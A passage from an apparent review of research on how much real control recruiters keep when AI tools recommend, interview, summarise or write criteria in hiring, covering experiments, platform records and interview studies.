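Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, did include wrong advice, but their task was about food. They showed 199 Mechanical Turk workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others met what the researchers call a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. There were three versions:

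- the participant decides first and can then revise the decision, as in the experiment by Langer and colleagues
- the suggestion appears only after a 30-second wait
- the suggestion appears only if the participant clicks a button to ask for it

The table shows how often participants identified the ingredient to replace. It averages the three versions, which did not differ significantly from each other.

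| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps made people much better at resisting bad advice, although they still did worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people caught more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that on the questions it got right, participants were correct about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with a forcing step.

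The forcing steps therefore increased actual control but didn't improve the answers on average. That control might still be worth having in hiring if an employer cares more about avoiding a few bad rejections than about overall accuracy, or if the software's mistakes mainly affect one group of applicants.

On average, participants only mildly disliked the forcing designs, though Buçinca and colleagues stress that people disliked the designs that helped most. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the designs that showed the suggestion immediately (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but ratings of trust, preference and difficulty did not differ significantly. The added time is a clearer drawback. A 30-second wait on each of the 200 payroll applications would add 100 minutes, and a recruiter could spend that time reading her email.

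The benefit may also depend on the person. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy it and those who don't improved by similar amounts at spotting the ingredient to remove. On the full task, which also required choosing the best substitute, only those who enjoy it improved significantly, from 2% to 11%. Recruiting is closer to the full task, because noticing a mistake only helps a recruiter who can then find a better candidate.

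### Explanations that change the wrong overrides

An explanation should help people override an AI selectively, by showing them when its reasons are bad. In the hotel-review experiment, explanations made people only slightly better at telling good advice from bad. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) examines a task closer to hiring, in which people predict someone's occupation from a short biography. The explanations highlighted the words behind the AI's prediction, which were sometimes relevant to the occupation and sometimes revealed the person's gender.

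The highlighted words affected whether participants thought the AI was fair, and their views on its fairness were related to how far they followed it. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas account, that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender. Those overrides were no more accurate than overrides made when the highlighted words looked relevant. Participants had noticed something suspicious about the AI's reasons, but this did not help them identify which predictions were wrong.

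Relevant-looking explanations had a worse effect, leading people to rely on the AI in a way that reinforced mistakes matching gender stereotypes. A model can infer gender from words that look like evidence of skill, so an explanation that highlights those words can make a biased prediction look fair. A vendor could reduce overrides by choosing an explanation method that highlights such words, without improving the recommendations.

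Explanations of this kind therefore influence people's decisions without giving them more meaningful control. They may even reduce it if recruiters feel better informed than they are. Explanations that cite a specific fact, such as a missing licence, might do better because the recruiter can check it against the application.

### Software that abstains or reports a tie

In all of these designs, the software always has a recommendation to give. It could instead abstain, passing the case to a person without a recommendation, or report a tie when it finds two candidates about equally good. More evidence might settle the question after an abstention, so it makes sense for the recruiter to call the applicant. If the software reports a tie, more reading may not help much, and she has to decide on some other basis.

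Abstention is usually justified by comparing the harm of a wrong rejection with the burden of having the recruiter read an application. If a wrong rejection is ten times as harmful to the employer as that extra reading, the software should reject only applicants for whom its chance of being wrong is below 10%, and send the recruiter the rest. If the employer also counts the applicant's loss, a wrong rejection becomes more harmful and the recruiter reads more applications. This rule works only if the software estimates its chance of being wrong accurately.

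*When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a paper on automated job interviews, argues that a program's confidence in its score is not enough reason to rely on it. An applicant may give only a partial account of how they handled a problem at work, which is too little evidence to rate their competence as good or bad. Software trained to produce a score will still produce one, perhaps with high confidence.

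Castleman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, apply the idea of ties to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They give a model pairs of résumés from equally qualified candidates of different races, allow it to abstain, and count how often it selects each candidate anyway. A model that picks one race more often fails the fairness test. They also check validity, which here means whether the model's choices respond to real differences in qualifications, because a model could otherwise look perfectly fair by always abstaining.

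These tests didn't include the people who use the models, so they can't show that abstention gives recruiters more control. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues gives some reason to expect it would, because the AI swayed choices between similar candidates, where accurate software would report a tie. But even without a recommendation, participants leaned away from White candidates for low-status jobs, so a recruiter left to break a tie may rely on her own stereotypes. She may also just pick whichever name comes first.

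Abstention also makes control harder to measure. Suppose the payroll recruiter overrides 20 of the software's 200 recommendations, and 16 of those 20 concern the 40 hardest applications. If the software starts to abstain on those 40, her override rate falls from 10% to 2.5% (4 of 160). Someone who saw only the rate might conclude that she had begun to defer to the software, even though she now decides 40 cases without a recommendation. *When AI Should Not Decide* therefore argues that anyone comparing disagreement rates should also report which applicants the software passes to a person and its coverage, the share of cases on which it gives a usable answer.

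The second of these could matter a good deal to applicants, because software is likely to abstain most often on people with unusual careers, like the wages clerk whose job title it did not recognise. If the recruiter reads all 40 abstentions, those applicants get more human attention than anyone else, but if she has time for only 20, the other 20 may still be waiting when the job is filled.

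## Records of recruiters working with AI on real platforms

The people in these experiments seldom had a real vacancy to fill. Records from working recruitment systems cover real vacancies over months or years, so they show what recruiters do in their ordinary jobs. But these records are harder to interpret, because recruiters often decide when to use the software, and the cases where they ignore it may be unusual in other ways.

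### A list that recruiters could skip

Recruiters at Jobindex, the Danish job portal, look for people who might suit an employer's vacancy and contact them about it. They can use or skip a list of the 100 CVs that the software rates as the best matches for the vacancy. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 recruitment tasks that recruiters completed in the 27 months up to July 2025. Recruiters consulted the list for 37,070 of these tasks and skipped it for the other 21,695 (37%).

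For the average job, a recruiter saw 106 people in the results, clicked on 24 for more detail and contacted 23. Recruiters therefore passed over more than three-quarters of these people based on a short summary.

Kaya and Bogers measured how the software and the recruiters affected the balance between women and men, using a parity ratio:

parity ratio = share of women contacted ÷ share of men contacted

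Both shares are calculated out of everyone whose CV was online at the time. A ratio of 1 means parity. If the database had 10,000 women and 10,000 men, and recruiters contacted 1,000 of the men, a ratio of 0.8 would mean they contacted 800 of the women. The same calculation works for the people recruiters viewed or clicked on, and for those the software recommended.

If Jobindex had contacted the software's top choices automatically, taking as many people for each job as the recruiter actually contacted, the ratio would have been 0.699. Recruiters came closer to parity, with or without the list:

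| | Viewed | Clicked | Contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| List skipped | 0.687 | 0.693 | 0.813 |
| List consulted, people from the list | 0.650 | 0.743 | 0.791 |
| List consulted, people from later searches | 0.754 | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| List consulted, both together | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.854 |

Dividing the last column by the first shows what recruiters did with the people they saw. They contacted women at a rate about 18% higher than men when they skipped the list, 22% higher when they chose from the list, and 16% higher in later searches. This is surprising, because the search results hide names, photos, dates of birth and gender. (Kaya and Bogers inferred gender from first names where people had not stated it.)

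Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may be aiming for diversity, consciously or not. But recruiters could also raise the ratio without thinking about gender, if the women they saw were better matches than the men. That would happen if the software held women to a higher standard. Its ranking fits this explanation, since the ratio was 0.699 among its top choices and 0.642 for the full list of 100.

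### Whether consulting the list helped

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together are more than the sum of their parts, because the ratio was 0.854 when recruiters consulted the list and 0.813 when they skipped it. The evidence for this is weak. In the text, they call the difference significant but give its size as 0.063, which is the gap between 0.876 and 0.813. The gap between 0.854 and 0.813 is 0.041.

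A bigger problem is that recruiters chose when to consult the list, often based on how difficult the job seemed and which industry it was in. The software made a list for every job, even when the recruiter ignored it, so its ratios show whether the jobs where recruiters consulted the list were like the jobs where they didn't. For the full list of 100, the software's ratio was 0.659 on the jobs where recruiters consulted it and 0.642 on all jobs, which implies about 0.61 on the jobs where they didn't. The difference between 0.659 and 0.61 is about as large as the difference in the recruiters' ratio between the same two sets of jobs, so the kind of vacancy could explain most or all of the apparent benefit of consulting the list.

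Comparisons within the 37,070 jobs where recruiters consulted the list avoid this problem. On those jobs, the ratio was 0.710 for the software's top choices, 0.791 for the people recruiters contacted from the list and 0.876 for those they found by searching afterwards. This is good evidence that recruiters changed the outcome, partly through whom they chose from the list and partly through whom they found by searching.

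The ratios also give a rough idea of how much recruiters relied on the list. Ratios of 0.791 and 0.876 combine into 0.854 only if about a quarter of the people recruiters contacted came from the list. The rest came from the recruiters' own searches, although some of those people may also have been on the list. The payroll recruiter can't search for candidates separately in this way.

However, parity is only an indirect sign of control, because two recruiters could contact entirely different people for the same job and have the same ratio. Differences between recruiters accounted for 2.7% of the variation in parity. This could mean that the shared search engine and instructions influence the gender balance more than any individual's judgement does, but it doesn't show that individuals have little influence on who gets contacted.

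A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination either, because the main figures compare the people contacted with the whole database, qualified or not. A month with many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if recruiters treated everyone alike, because men have 81% of the CVs in that field. But when Kaya and Bogers compared people within each field, women were still under-represented in 74 of 87. In childcare, where women have 64% of the CVs, the ratio was 0.73. Executive management, which is 75% men, was one of the exceptions, with a ratio of 1.39.

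Jobindex knows how the people its recruiters contact reply, but not which of them get the job, so its records provide little evidence about the quality of the matches. Of about 1.35 million contacts, 15% led to a positive reply, 14% to a negative one and 71% to none. Jobs with higher parity had very slightly more positive replies (a correlation of 0.067), so there is no sign that contacting more women produced worse matches. But replies only show whether candidates are interested in the job, and the employer may still reject them.

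### Interviews by AI and decisions by recruiters

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm, on hiring for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the experiment randomly divided 67,056 applicants into three groups. It assigned 40,103 to a phone interview with an AI agent and 13,557 to an interview with a recruiter, and let the other 13,396 choose between the two.

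The AI agent interviewed applicants using the same guide as the recruiters, with up to 14 topics, and could ask follow-up questions. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. Applicants who completed the interview then took a test of English and analytical skills. Afterwards a recruiter reviewed the transcript, the recording and the test results, scored the interview from 1 to 3, and decided whether to make an offer, without a recommendation from the AI agent.

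| Share of all applicants | Recruiter interviewed | AI interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed a month after starting | 4.62% | 5.42% |

All three differences are statistically clear, with increases of 12%, 18% and 17%. The last increase arose because the AI interviews led to more people starting work, not because retention improved. Of the people who started, 82% in both groups were still there after a month. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add, in a revised *Voice AI in Firms*, that the hired workers were no less productive.

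Recruiters had expected worse results. Of the 173 the firm surveyed, 48% predicted lower retention after AI interviews and only 13% predicted higher retention. If an employer had let its recruiters decide whether to adopt the AI interviewer, they might well have rejected it.

The transcripts suggest why offers increased. Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Recruiters were much more likely to end an interview early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough. Stopping early saves time and uses the recruiter's judgement, but it leaves less information for the decision. Recruiters had more to read from the AI interviews but couldn't follow up on an odd answer, because the conversation was already over.

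About 5% of the AI interviewer's interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% because of a technical failure. Offer rates increased even with these applicants included.

### How recruiters weighed the AI's interviews

Recruiters gave the AI's interviews slightly higher scores than their own, an average of 2.01 compared with 1.90. They then gave those scores less weight. Jabarian and Henkel estimated how much the chance of an offer rose with a better result on each measure, holding the others constant. These figures come from applicants who attended in person, because recruiters did not have to record scores for the others. An increase of one standard deviation, a common yardstick for how much scores vary, had the following association with offers:

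| | After the recruiter's own interview | After an AI interview |
|---|---|---|
| Interview score | +10.0 points | +7.1 points |
| Language test | +11.5 points | +13.7 points |
| Analytical test | +2.8 points | +2.9 points |

Jabarian and Henkel infer that recruiters trust an interview less when they did not conduct it, and so rely more on the test. The shift was concentrated among recruiters who said interviews matter more to them than tests, which supports this explanation. If it is right, recruiters adjusted for where the information came from rather than simply accepting what the AI gave them, which is a sign of actual control.

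Some of the drop from 10.0 to 7.1 points could reflect the order in which recruiters score and decide, rather than lower trust. A recruiter who conducts an interview may decide during the conversation and then choose a score that fits the decision. The score would then predict the offer well without having influenced it. After an AI interview, the recruiter is more likely to score first and decide later.

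Offer rates for individual recruiters are further evidence of human control. Among the 61 recruiters who handled at least 25 applications with each type of interview, those who made many offers after their own interviews also made many after AI interviews, with a correlation of 0.87. Recruiters still applied different standards from one another when AI did the interviewing. The correlation could partly reflect where they worked and which vacancies they were filling, although the scheduling program assigned applicants to recruiters in rotation. It was weaker for remote applicants (0.47) than for those who came in person (0.83).

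Decisions took longer after AI interviews. Among remote applicants who eventually started work, the median time from first interview contact to an offer was 6.7 days when the AI did the interview and 2.6 days when a recruiter did. Recruiters may have reviewed unfamiliar applicants more carefully, or the files may just have waited in a queue. The delay outweighed the time saved by scheduling interviews sooner, so the whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 with a recruiter.

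These results come from a setting where control is unusually simple. The firm needs a constant supply of workers, so a recruiter only has to decide whether each applicant is good enough. A recruiter filling a single vacancy has to choose between good applicants, and might find that harder without having met them. The paper discloses that Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

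### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Jabarian and Henkel's experiment had no recommendation to override. The best-known field evidence on overrides is older and comes from Hoffman, Kahn and Li's *Discretion in Hiring*, a 2015 working paper published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018. They studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. A program rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on which answers had predicted good performance in the past. The companies encouraged managers to consider the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

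A manager might hire a yellow applicant over a green one for a good reason or a bad one. Hoffman and colleagues describe the manager's motives with a simple formula:

*U* = (1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*

Here *a* is what the applicant is worth to the employer, *b* is anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken impression, and *k* is the weight the manager gives *b*. A manager who learns something useful about *a* in an interview and a manager with a high *k* will both sometimes depart from the test. They can be told apart by the quality of the people they hire, but not by the number of departures. Departures based on good information should improve that quality, and departures based on bias should lower it.

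To compare managers fairly, the researchers counted exceptions relative to the largest number possible:

exception rate = exceptions made ÷ most exceptions possible with those applicants

Suppose a manager has five green, three yellow and two red applicants, and hires two greens and a yellow. Hiring the yellow ahead of the three remaining greens counts as three exceptions. Hiring both reds and a yellow would have produced the most exceptions possible, 19. The exception rate is therefore 3 ÷ 19, or 16%, although one of the three hires went against the test.

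The average exception rate was 22%, and some managers consistently made more exceptions than others. This is one of the few override figures from real hiring, but it doesn't measure the share of hires that went against the test.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. With all the controls, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher than another's (about 10 percentage points) hired people who stayed about 6% less time. The median worker stayed 99 days, so that is about six days. People hired by managers near the top of the range of exception rates stayed about 15% less time than people hired by managers near the bottom.

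The test lengthened hires' stays in the job by about 25%. The gain was closer to 9% at workplaces where managers overruled the test at a rate one standard deviation above average. Even there, hiring was probably no worse than before the test.

The companies did not assign discretion at random, which weakens the comparison somewhat. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant turned the job down would appear to have made an exception. Hoffman and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis using only cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely.

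They also looked at applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer, which could be chance. The evidence that managers made mistakes is therefore strongest where they hired reds. Choosing a yellow over a green may have done little harm.

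### Whether tenure is the right measure

The length of a person's stay is only part of what makes a good hire. A manager might knowingly choose someone who will leave after three months because that person will do better work in the meantime. The comparison may also favour the test, because its provider advertised it as a way to reduce turnover.

Hoffman and colleagues checked this with output per hour, which they had for about a quarter of the workers. Those hired by managers who made more exceptions produced slightly less, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The data rule out all but a very small gain in output, which answers the objection about speed fairly well. Output per hour doesn't measure accuracy, politeness to customers or reliability, and the data leave out anyone who quit before finishing training.

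Tenure is also a better measure in these companies than it would be elsewhere. New workers spent weeks in paid training, so someone who left after a month had cost the employer money and produced little. For the payroll analyst, one serious mistake with everyone's wages would matter far more than an extra six days in the job. Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers' private impressions may be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks, or where managers supervise the people they hire and can learn from their mistakes. The managers in their study generally did not supervise their hires.

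### Whether more control produces better hires

Giving the decision-maker more control doesn't reliably produce better hires. It should help when that person knows something relevant that the software doesn't and wants what the employer wants. The managers who overruled the test seem to have failed to meet at least one of those conditions often enough to do harm. This fits Dell'Acqua's experiment, in which recruiters overrode a fairly accurate AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

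A newer experiment raises doubts about how much recruiters learn from interviews. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately score recorded interviews for technology jobs in the United States. A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether applicants had found work and how senior they were. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, clustered too closely and depended heavily on the answer to the first question.

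These are serious weaknesses, but the comparison is imperfect. Most Fortune 100 companies use the same tool. If some of them had used it to assess these applicants for other jobs, its scores would predict success partly because they had helped cause it. Career success across the whole market also differs from success in the particular job. And because the recruiters and the AI worked separately, the experiment doesn't show how well a recruiter would do after seeing the AI's score.

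Jabarian is more cautious, saying in Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* that employers can't yet leave the in-depth evaluation of candidates entirely to AI. His own experiment can't settle this, since a recruiter evaluated the candidates however they were interviewed. It does show that recruiters can hand over the interview without worse results. An employer could therefore reduce a recruiter's control at one stage and keep it at another, depending on where the recruiter improves the results.

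How much AI adds to a manager's own judgment will vary with the job. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, suggests that AI interview reports may be especially informative for early-career technical jobs, because the CVs of people with little experience contain relatively little information. For a senior post, a manager may know the field well enough to recognise a good work history that the software underrates.

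Recruiters' involvement improved the outcome at Jobindex, which seems to conflict with the results of Hoffman and colleagues, but the two studies measured different outcomes. Recruiters could contact a more gender-balanced group and still end up with hires who leave sooner, and neither study measured both. The recruiters at Jobindex also used their control to add candidates, while the managers with the test used it to choose among existing ones. Adding candidates can do little harm if someone checks them carefully, whereas a bad final choice leads directly to a bad hire.

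If managers' overrides turn out badly, Hoffman and colleagues suggest that an employer could limit overrides by managers who make many, tell managers how their hires turned out, or link their pay more closely to those results, rather than forbidding overrides altogether. Feedback seems the best place to start, because it could also improve the judgement of managers who have useful information. A strict limit would stop those managers from using that information and could demoralise the others.

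### What the companies' records leave out

Researchers could do these studies only because companies gave them access, and the companies kept some details confidential. The provider of the hiring test is anonymous, and Hoffman and colleagues could not reveal the workers' exact job. Jabarian and Henkel could not name the vendor of the AI interviewer. At Jobindex, only Kaya, who works for the company, had access to the data. Outsiders therefore can't easily repeat the analyses or find out whether the same software performs differently elsewhere.

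Some of the missing information is needed to assess human control. Hoffman and colleagues had no data on job offers, so they could not tell whether a hire was an override or a second choice after someone else declined. Kaya and Bogers report parity for people contacted from the list and from later searches, but their results table doesn't give the number of people in each group, so the figure of one-quarter is only an estimate. Jobindex's click records come close to showing how often recruiters pass over someone without opening their CV. But the people in its database have not applied for the job, so the records can't show how often employers reject applicants without reading their applications.

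Vendors whose software logs every click could calculate that figure for their customers, along with the override rate. They have little commercial reason to publish either, because an override rate can look bad whether it is low or high. The 22% from Hoffman and colleagues describes managers who saw a coloured rating from a questionnaire more than ten years ago, so it is no substitute for these figures. A recruiter who now reads an AI's written summary of a candidate may not know when she is departing from its advice.

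## What recruiters say and do at work: interviews and observation

Platform records seldom show who wrote the criteria for a job, or whether anyone checked an AI's summary before a manager read it. Recruiters can describe these parts of their work, although they may misjudge how much the software affects their choices. Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals, who overwhelmingly said they controlled their hiring decisions. Many also described AI writing job descriptions, interview questions and rubrics, and summarising what candidates said, with little human checking.

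### Who the recruiters were

The researchers searched active job advertisements on LinkedIn for people who were hiring. They contacted 560 people, of whom 41 showed interest and 19 took part. An acquaintance and two referrals brought the sample to 22. All had used generative AI for hiring in their current job or in one they had left within the past eight months. Each spoke to the researchers over Zoom for about an hour between September and December 2025 and received $50. Participants came from eight sectors, including technology, healthcare and publishing, and most used ChatGPT. Those who stated their experience had between one and 27 years.

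The team began its analysis of the transcripts with 14 codes based on its research questions and earlier work on human agency. They added 67 more after a close reading of two transcripts, tried the codes out on other transcripts, discussed their disagreements and ended up with 54. One code, "Deference to AI", covers any instance in which a participant trusts AI. This is broad because it includes trust that may be justified, such as that of a recruiter who has compared a tool's output with her own work for months. The paper reports themes and quotations, but not how many of the 22 participants left AI output unchecked.

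People with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to talk, and three participants held back details because of company policy. The sample can show that certain habits exist among US recruiters who use generative AI, but not how common they are.

### Criteria that AI writes

In the payroll example, a chatbot turned the manager's call into requirements and interview questions, and the recruiter changed a few words. A director of recruitment with 27 years' experience described a similar routine. His team has Gemini, Google's chatbot, transcribe the conversation with the hiring manager and sort it into themes. The team then uses AI to write the interview questions and rubrics, and he said they "don't have to do too much beyond that". He also said his company didn't use AI to make any real decisions in hiring.

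Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because it supplies the criteria and information for a decision, and the people making the decision barely notice. They also examined the features of common hiring software and found AI at every stage except the final offer.

The director also said that his team had used an AI-written rubric without reviewing it, and that its seventh item did not belong. Nobody noticed in time, and his staff later asked him whether they should have questioned candidates about that item. According to Surati and colleagues, this led to an inappropriate ranking of candidates.

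Suppose the rubric for the payroll analyst has ten items worth up to five points each, including "presentation skills", which the chatbot added and the manager never mentioned. On the other nine items, one finalist has 36 points and the other has 35. The interviewers asked neither of them about presentations, so they guess, giving the first finalist 2 points and the second 4. The second finalist wins by 39 to 38. People gave every score and no software recommended anyone, but an item that nobody wanted changed who came first.

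The incident is also some evidence of human control, since a person found the mistake and wanted his staff to look out for others. But he found it only after the team had used the rubric, and a mistaken item that sounded more sensible might have stayed in for years. Surati and colleagues don't report whether the mistake changed who got the job.

Their claim that recruiters do not recognise AI's influence goes too far. Another director said that AI builds his team's profile of an ideal candidate, and from that a job description and an interview plan. He said it helps to make decisions because "you are going to lean on it" for information. The first director said that he used AI for everything around "the picking", and "just a little bit in the picking". Both seem to know that AI contributes a good deal, but the first doesn't seem to count most of it as decision-making. If so, telling recruiters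 that AI shapes their work won't change much, because they would also need a reason to take a rubric as seriously as the choice of whom to hire.

### Summaries that nobody checks

A talent acquisition specialist with five years' experience uses an AI note-taker to record all his interviews. He asks its chatbot to summarise the candidate's answers, then puts the result in the file for the hiring manager. The full transcript is available, but he said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to go back to it. A senior recruiter tells her software which topic to summarise, such as experience with large corporate clients, and copies the answer into the candidate's scorecard. The software selects which parts of the conversation to report on that topic.

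Surati and colleagues treat this as a transfer of control to AI, but before AI the hiring manager would probably have relied on the recruiter's notes, which also left things out and which he could not have checked against a transcript. The recruiter loses some control when summaries replace her notes, because the notes reflected her own view of what mattered. The manager may lose none, since he depended on someone else's account either way, and he may gain some if the summaries are more complete than her notes were.

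Interviews can't show how the material a manager reads affects a hiring decision, because nobody knows what the same manager would have decided about the same candidate after reading different material. An employer could test this by choosing at random whether managers get an AI summary or a recruiter's notes for each candidate. Surati and colleagues say researchers need better tools for measuring how intermediate outputs like these affect a decision.

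One participant, a chief executive, did describe how AI had changed her mind. She had not wanted to hire an applicant because someone on her team already knew the woman. ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who did very well on the take-home tasks. The chief executive hired her, and thought it important that ChatGPT was "not biased". Her account suggests that the shortlist made a difference, although the tasks might have persuaded her without it. She also saw ChatGPT's influence as correcting her own bias, so she might not have described it as a loss of control.

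### Whether giving instructions amounts to control

In the study's clearest case of delegation, a senior recruiter who uses an AI agent to screen applicants said she could "almost blindly" send the 15% it had approved to an interview. She still felt in control, because she was "the responsible one" and the bot would only do what she told it.

Responsibility alone is a weak argument, since people are often held responsible for things they could not have changed. Her point about instructions is better, and close to the philosophical case for delegation. If her instructions are clear, the agent carries out her judgement when it approves something. Her trust may also be based on experience, since she said her company trains every new team member to use the bots because it has had success with them.

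Her argument works much better for the 15% than for everyone else. An interviewer may notice if the agent approves someone unsuitable, but nobody later in the process will meet a suitable person it passes over. Surati and colleagues do not say whether she reads any of the other 85%. A bot also cannot simply follow an instruction that leaves room for interpretation. For example, "experience with large clients" could exclude a person who ran one very large account at a small firm, and the recruiter would not find out unless she looked.

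Another participant used an AI tool in her office for the first round of screening. She compared it to a filter that saves her time, and said she didn't need to double-check whom it removed because she trusted it. She gave no sign of having reviewed rejected applications to see whether the tool was reliable.

Recruiters also left low-scoring applications unread before generative AI. For *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice*, Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 recruiters and HR professionals, most of them in North America, between June and September 2020. An analyst whose employer used computer games to score internship applicants said the bottom tier was rarely reviewed. A consultant trained in occupational psychology objected to such hard cut-offs and thought the scores should only add to what recruiters already knew about a candidate.

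One manager in the same study set his cut-off score after seeing how many assessments had come in and how the scores were spread, so that the company would still save time. He had real control because he chose the number himself. But workload affected his choice, so whether an applicant got through could depend on how many others had applied that month.

Li and colleagues also found that people took less part in evaluating candidates as the scale of hiring grew. Their cases ranged from an agency filling a few dozen varied posts to a multinational filling thousands of identical call-centre jobs. The ICO's talks with employers showed that the gap between what recruiters believe and what they do exists in the UK as well as the United States.

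### Pressure to use AI

A recruiter might check every output carefully and still have no say in whether to use AI. One senior specialist told Surati and colleagues that using AI to be more productive would be a corporate goal for the following year, and that her leader had told every department to look for ways to do it. Another said the company was asking for it. Others worried about competitors. One director thought companies that don't use AI will die, and a chief executive said avoiding it would make her company less competitive.

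Some of the pressure to adopt AI comes from colleagues. Recruiters noticed that others were filling posts faster with AI. The chief executive said that staff had pressed her for a company ChatGPT account, and she wondered whether they needed one. Adoption was partly her own decision, so her worry about competitors constrained her differently from the way an order from a superior would.

Everyone in the sample used generative AI, so a recruiter who had successfully refused to use it could not have taken part. The interviews are good evidence of how the pressure feels, but they can't show how often people give in to it. Some participants limited what they used AI for. One refused to trust it at all for screening, and another wanted none in job interviews. But a recruiter with a year's experience could not think of any task she wouldn't give it.

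The people Li and colleagues interviewed in 2020 seem to have had more choice, though they too were a small group. One director gave up an AI search tool because he could do the same work by hand in a little more time. A senior sourcer liked his so much that he paid for it himself when his employer wouldn't. He also overrode a company rule requiring every candidate to complete an automated assessment, because highly skilled candidates kept refusing. One of the people he exempted became his best hire. At another company, recruiters strongly resisted a chatbot that asked applicants the same questions they did, and their manager told them to ask different ones.

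Vendors can also reduce a recruiter's control without any decision by the employer. A technical recruiter in the same study distrusted automatic matches because some of her best hires met only three-quarters of the requirements. She wrote her own searches instead, but found that websites were removing the manual options. She also avoided voting matches up or down, because she used her employer's account and feared that her votes would change what colleagues saw. The senior sourcer did vote, but after he liked a number of Google employees, the software showed him only Google employees, and he had no precise way to correct it.

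### AI-written applications and gut feeling

Applicants also use generative AI, and recruiters say this has pushed them to use more of it themselves. A person who would once have read an advertisement and decided not to apply can now have software do it. One participant asked why a salesperson would apply for a job as a content editor. Recruiters use filters to screen applications, so applicants have AI rewrite their CVs to match the job description.

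A close match to the job advertisement can make recruiters suspicious. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that there is no such thing as a perfect candidate, so she closely checks the experience of anyone who looks like one. Another treats words in bold as a "yellow flag". A third complained of the time she spends finding out whether applicants are real. These habits may catch some frauds, but they also count against someone who really has done the advertised job for ten years. Surati and colleagues did not test whether recruiters can recognise AI-written applications, and bold type is weak evidence that AI wrote one.

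Recruiters said they trusted CVs and cover letters less and fell back on "gut instinct", "vibe checks" and their sense of who would fit the culture. Several saw this as the part of their work AI could not take over. These judgments give recruiters actual control and may bring in knowledge the software lacks. One senior recruiter said she knew each team's own culture and could tell who would suit it. But a feeling about fit can also be a preference for familiar people, and another participant admitted there was "so much room for bias" in hers.

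Surati and colleagues argue that AI may increase this kind of bias by making recruiters rely more on instinct. This is plausible, but recruiters already relied on instinct more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Fernandez Cruz (2024), in *How Process Experts Enable and Constrain Fairness in AI-Driven Hiring*, interviewed 42 US recruiters between October 2020 and August 2021. All of them used AI tools, usually LinkedIn's, to search for candidates, and a majority also judged people by signs their tools did not score.

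Some recruiters looked for "polish" in profile photographs or worked out a person's age from their graduation year. A recruiter for law firms would not send even her best candidate to a conservative firm if that person's profile supported Black Lives Matter. Another, filling posts in Asia for a wealth management firm, took a manager's hints as a request for Asian applicants only. Eighteen of the 42 said that managors had directly asked them to find candidates of a particular race or gender to meet diversity quotas. So recruiters had plenty of control over the software's results, and some used it in ways that would raise serious concerns under employment law. To show that generative AI has made this worse, researchers would need to compare the same recruiters' decisions before and after it arrived.

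People can also create hidden influences like those Surati and colleagues attribute to AI. One recruiter in the earlier study scored candidates' leadership from 1 to 5 by looking at LinkedIn and making what he called a best guess, then uploaded the score to the candidate's file. He gave a student body president a high score and an after-school tutor a low one. A manager who later reads the score knows as little about how it was produced as one who reads an AI's summary.

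Six of the 42 kept strictly to the requirements in the advertisement. Fernandez Cruz explains that they had strict guidelines from hiring managers or, like one agency recruiter, knew little about the firm they were recruiting for. A recruiter who doesn't know what an employer needs has little basis for departing from the software. Outsourcing recruitment could therefore reduce human control even if the software stays the same.

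### Skills lost and skills never learned

Deskilling is the loss of a professional skill because software now does the task. Surati and colleagues see it among their participants, especially the junior ones. The chief executive said she was not going to read CVs herself, because it was like reading a book. The recruiter with a year's experience was trying to become more independent of ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. Another recruiter, who has AI write her screening questions for technical jobs, said she was "just reading from a prompter". She thought she would know much more if someone trained her.

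These are three different problems. The chief executive may still be able to judge a CV and just dislike doing it. The junior recruiter may never have learned to do her job without ChatGPT, and so have no earlier skill to lose. The third person has stopped short of learning something new. Showing deskilling in the strict sense would take a test, such as comparing how well experienced recruiters screen without AI before they adopt it and again a year later.

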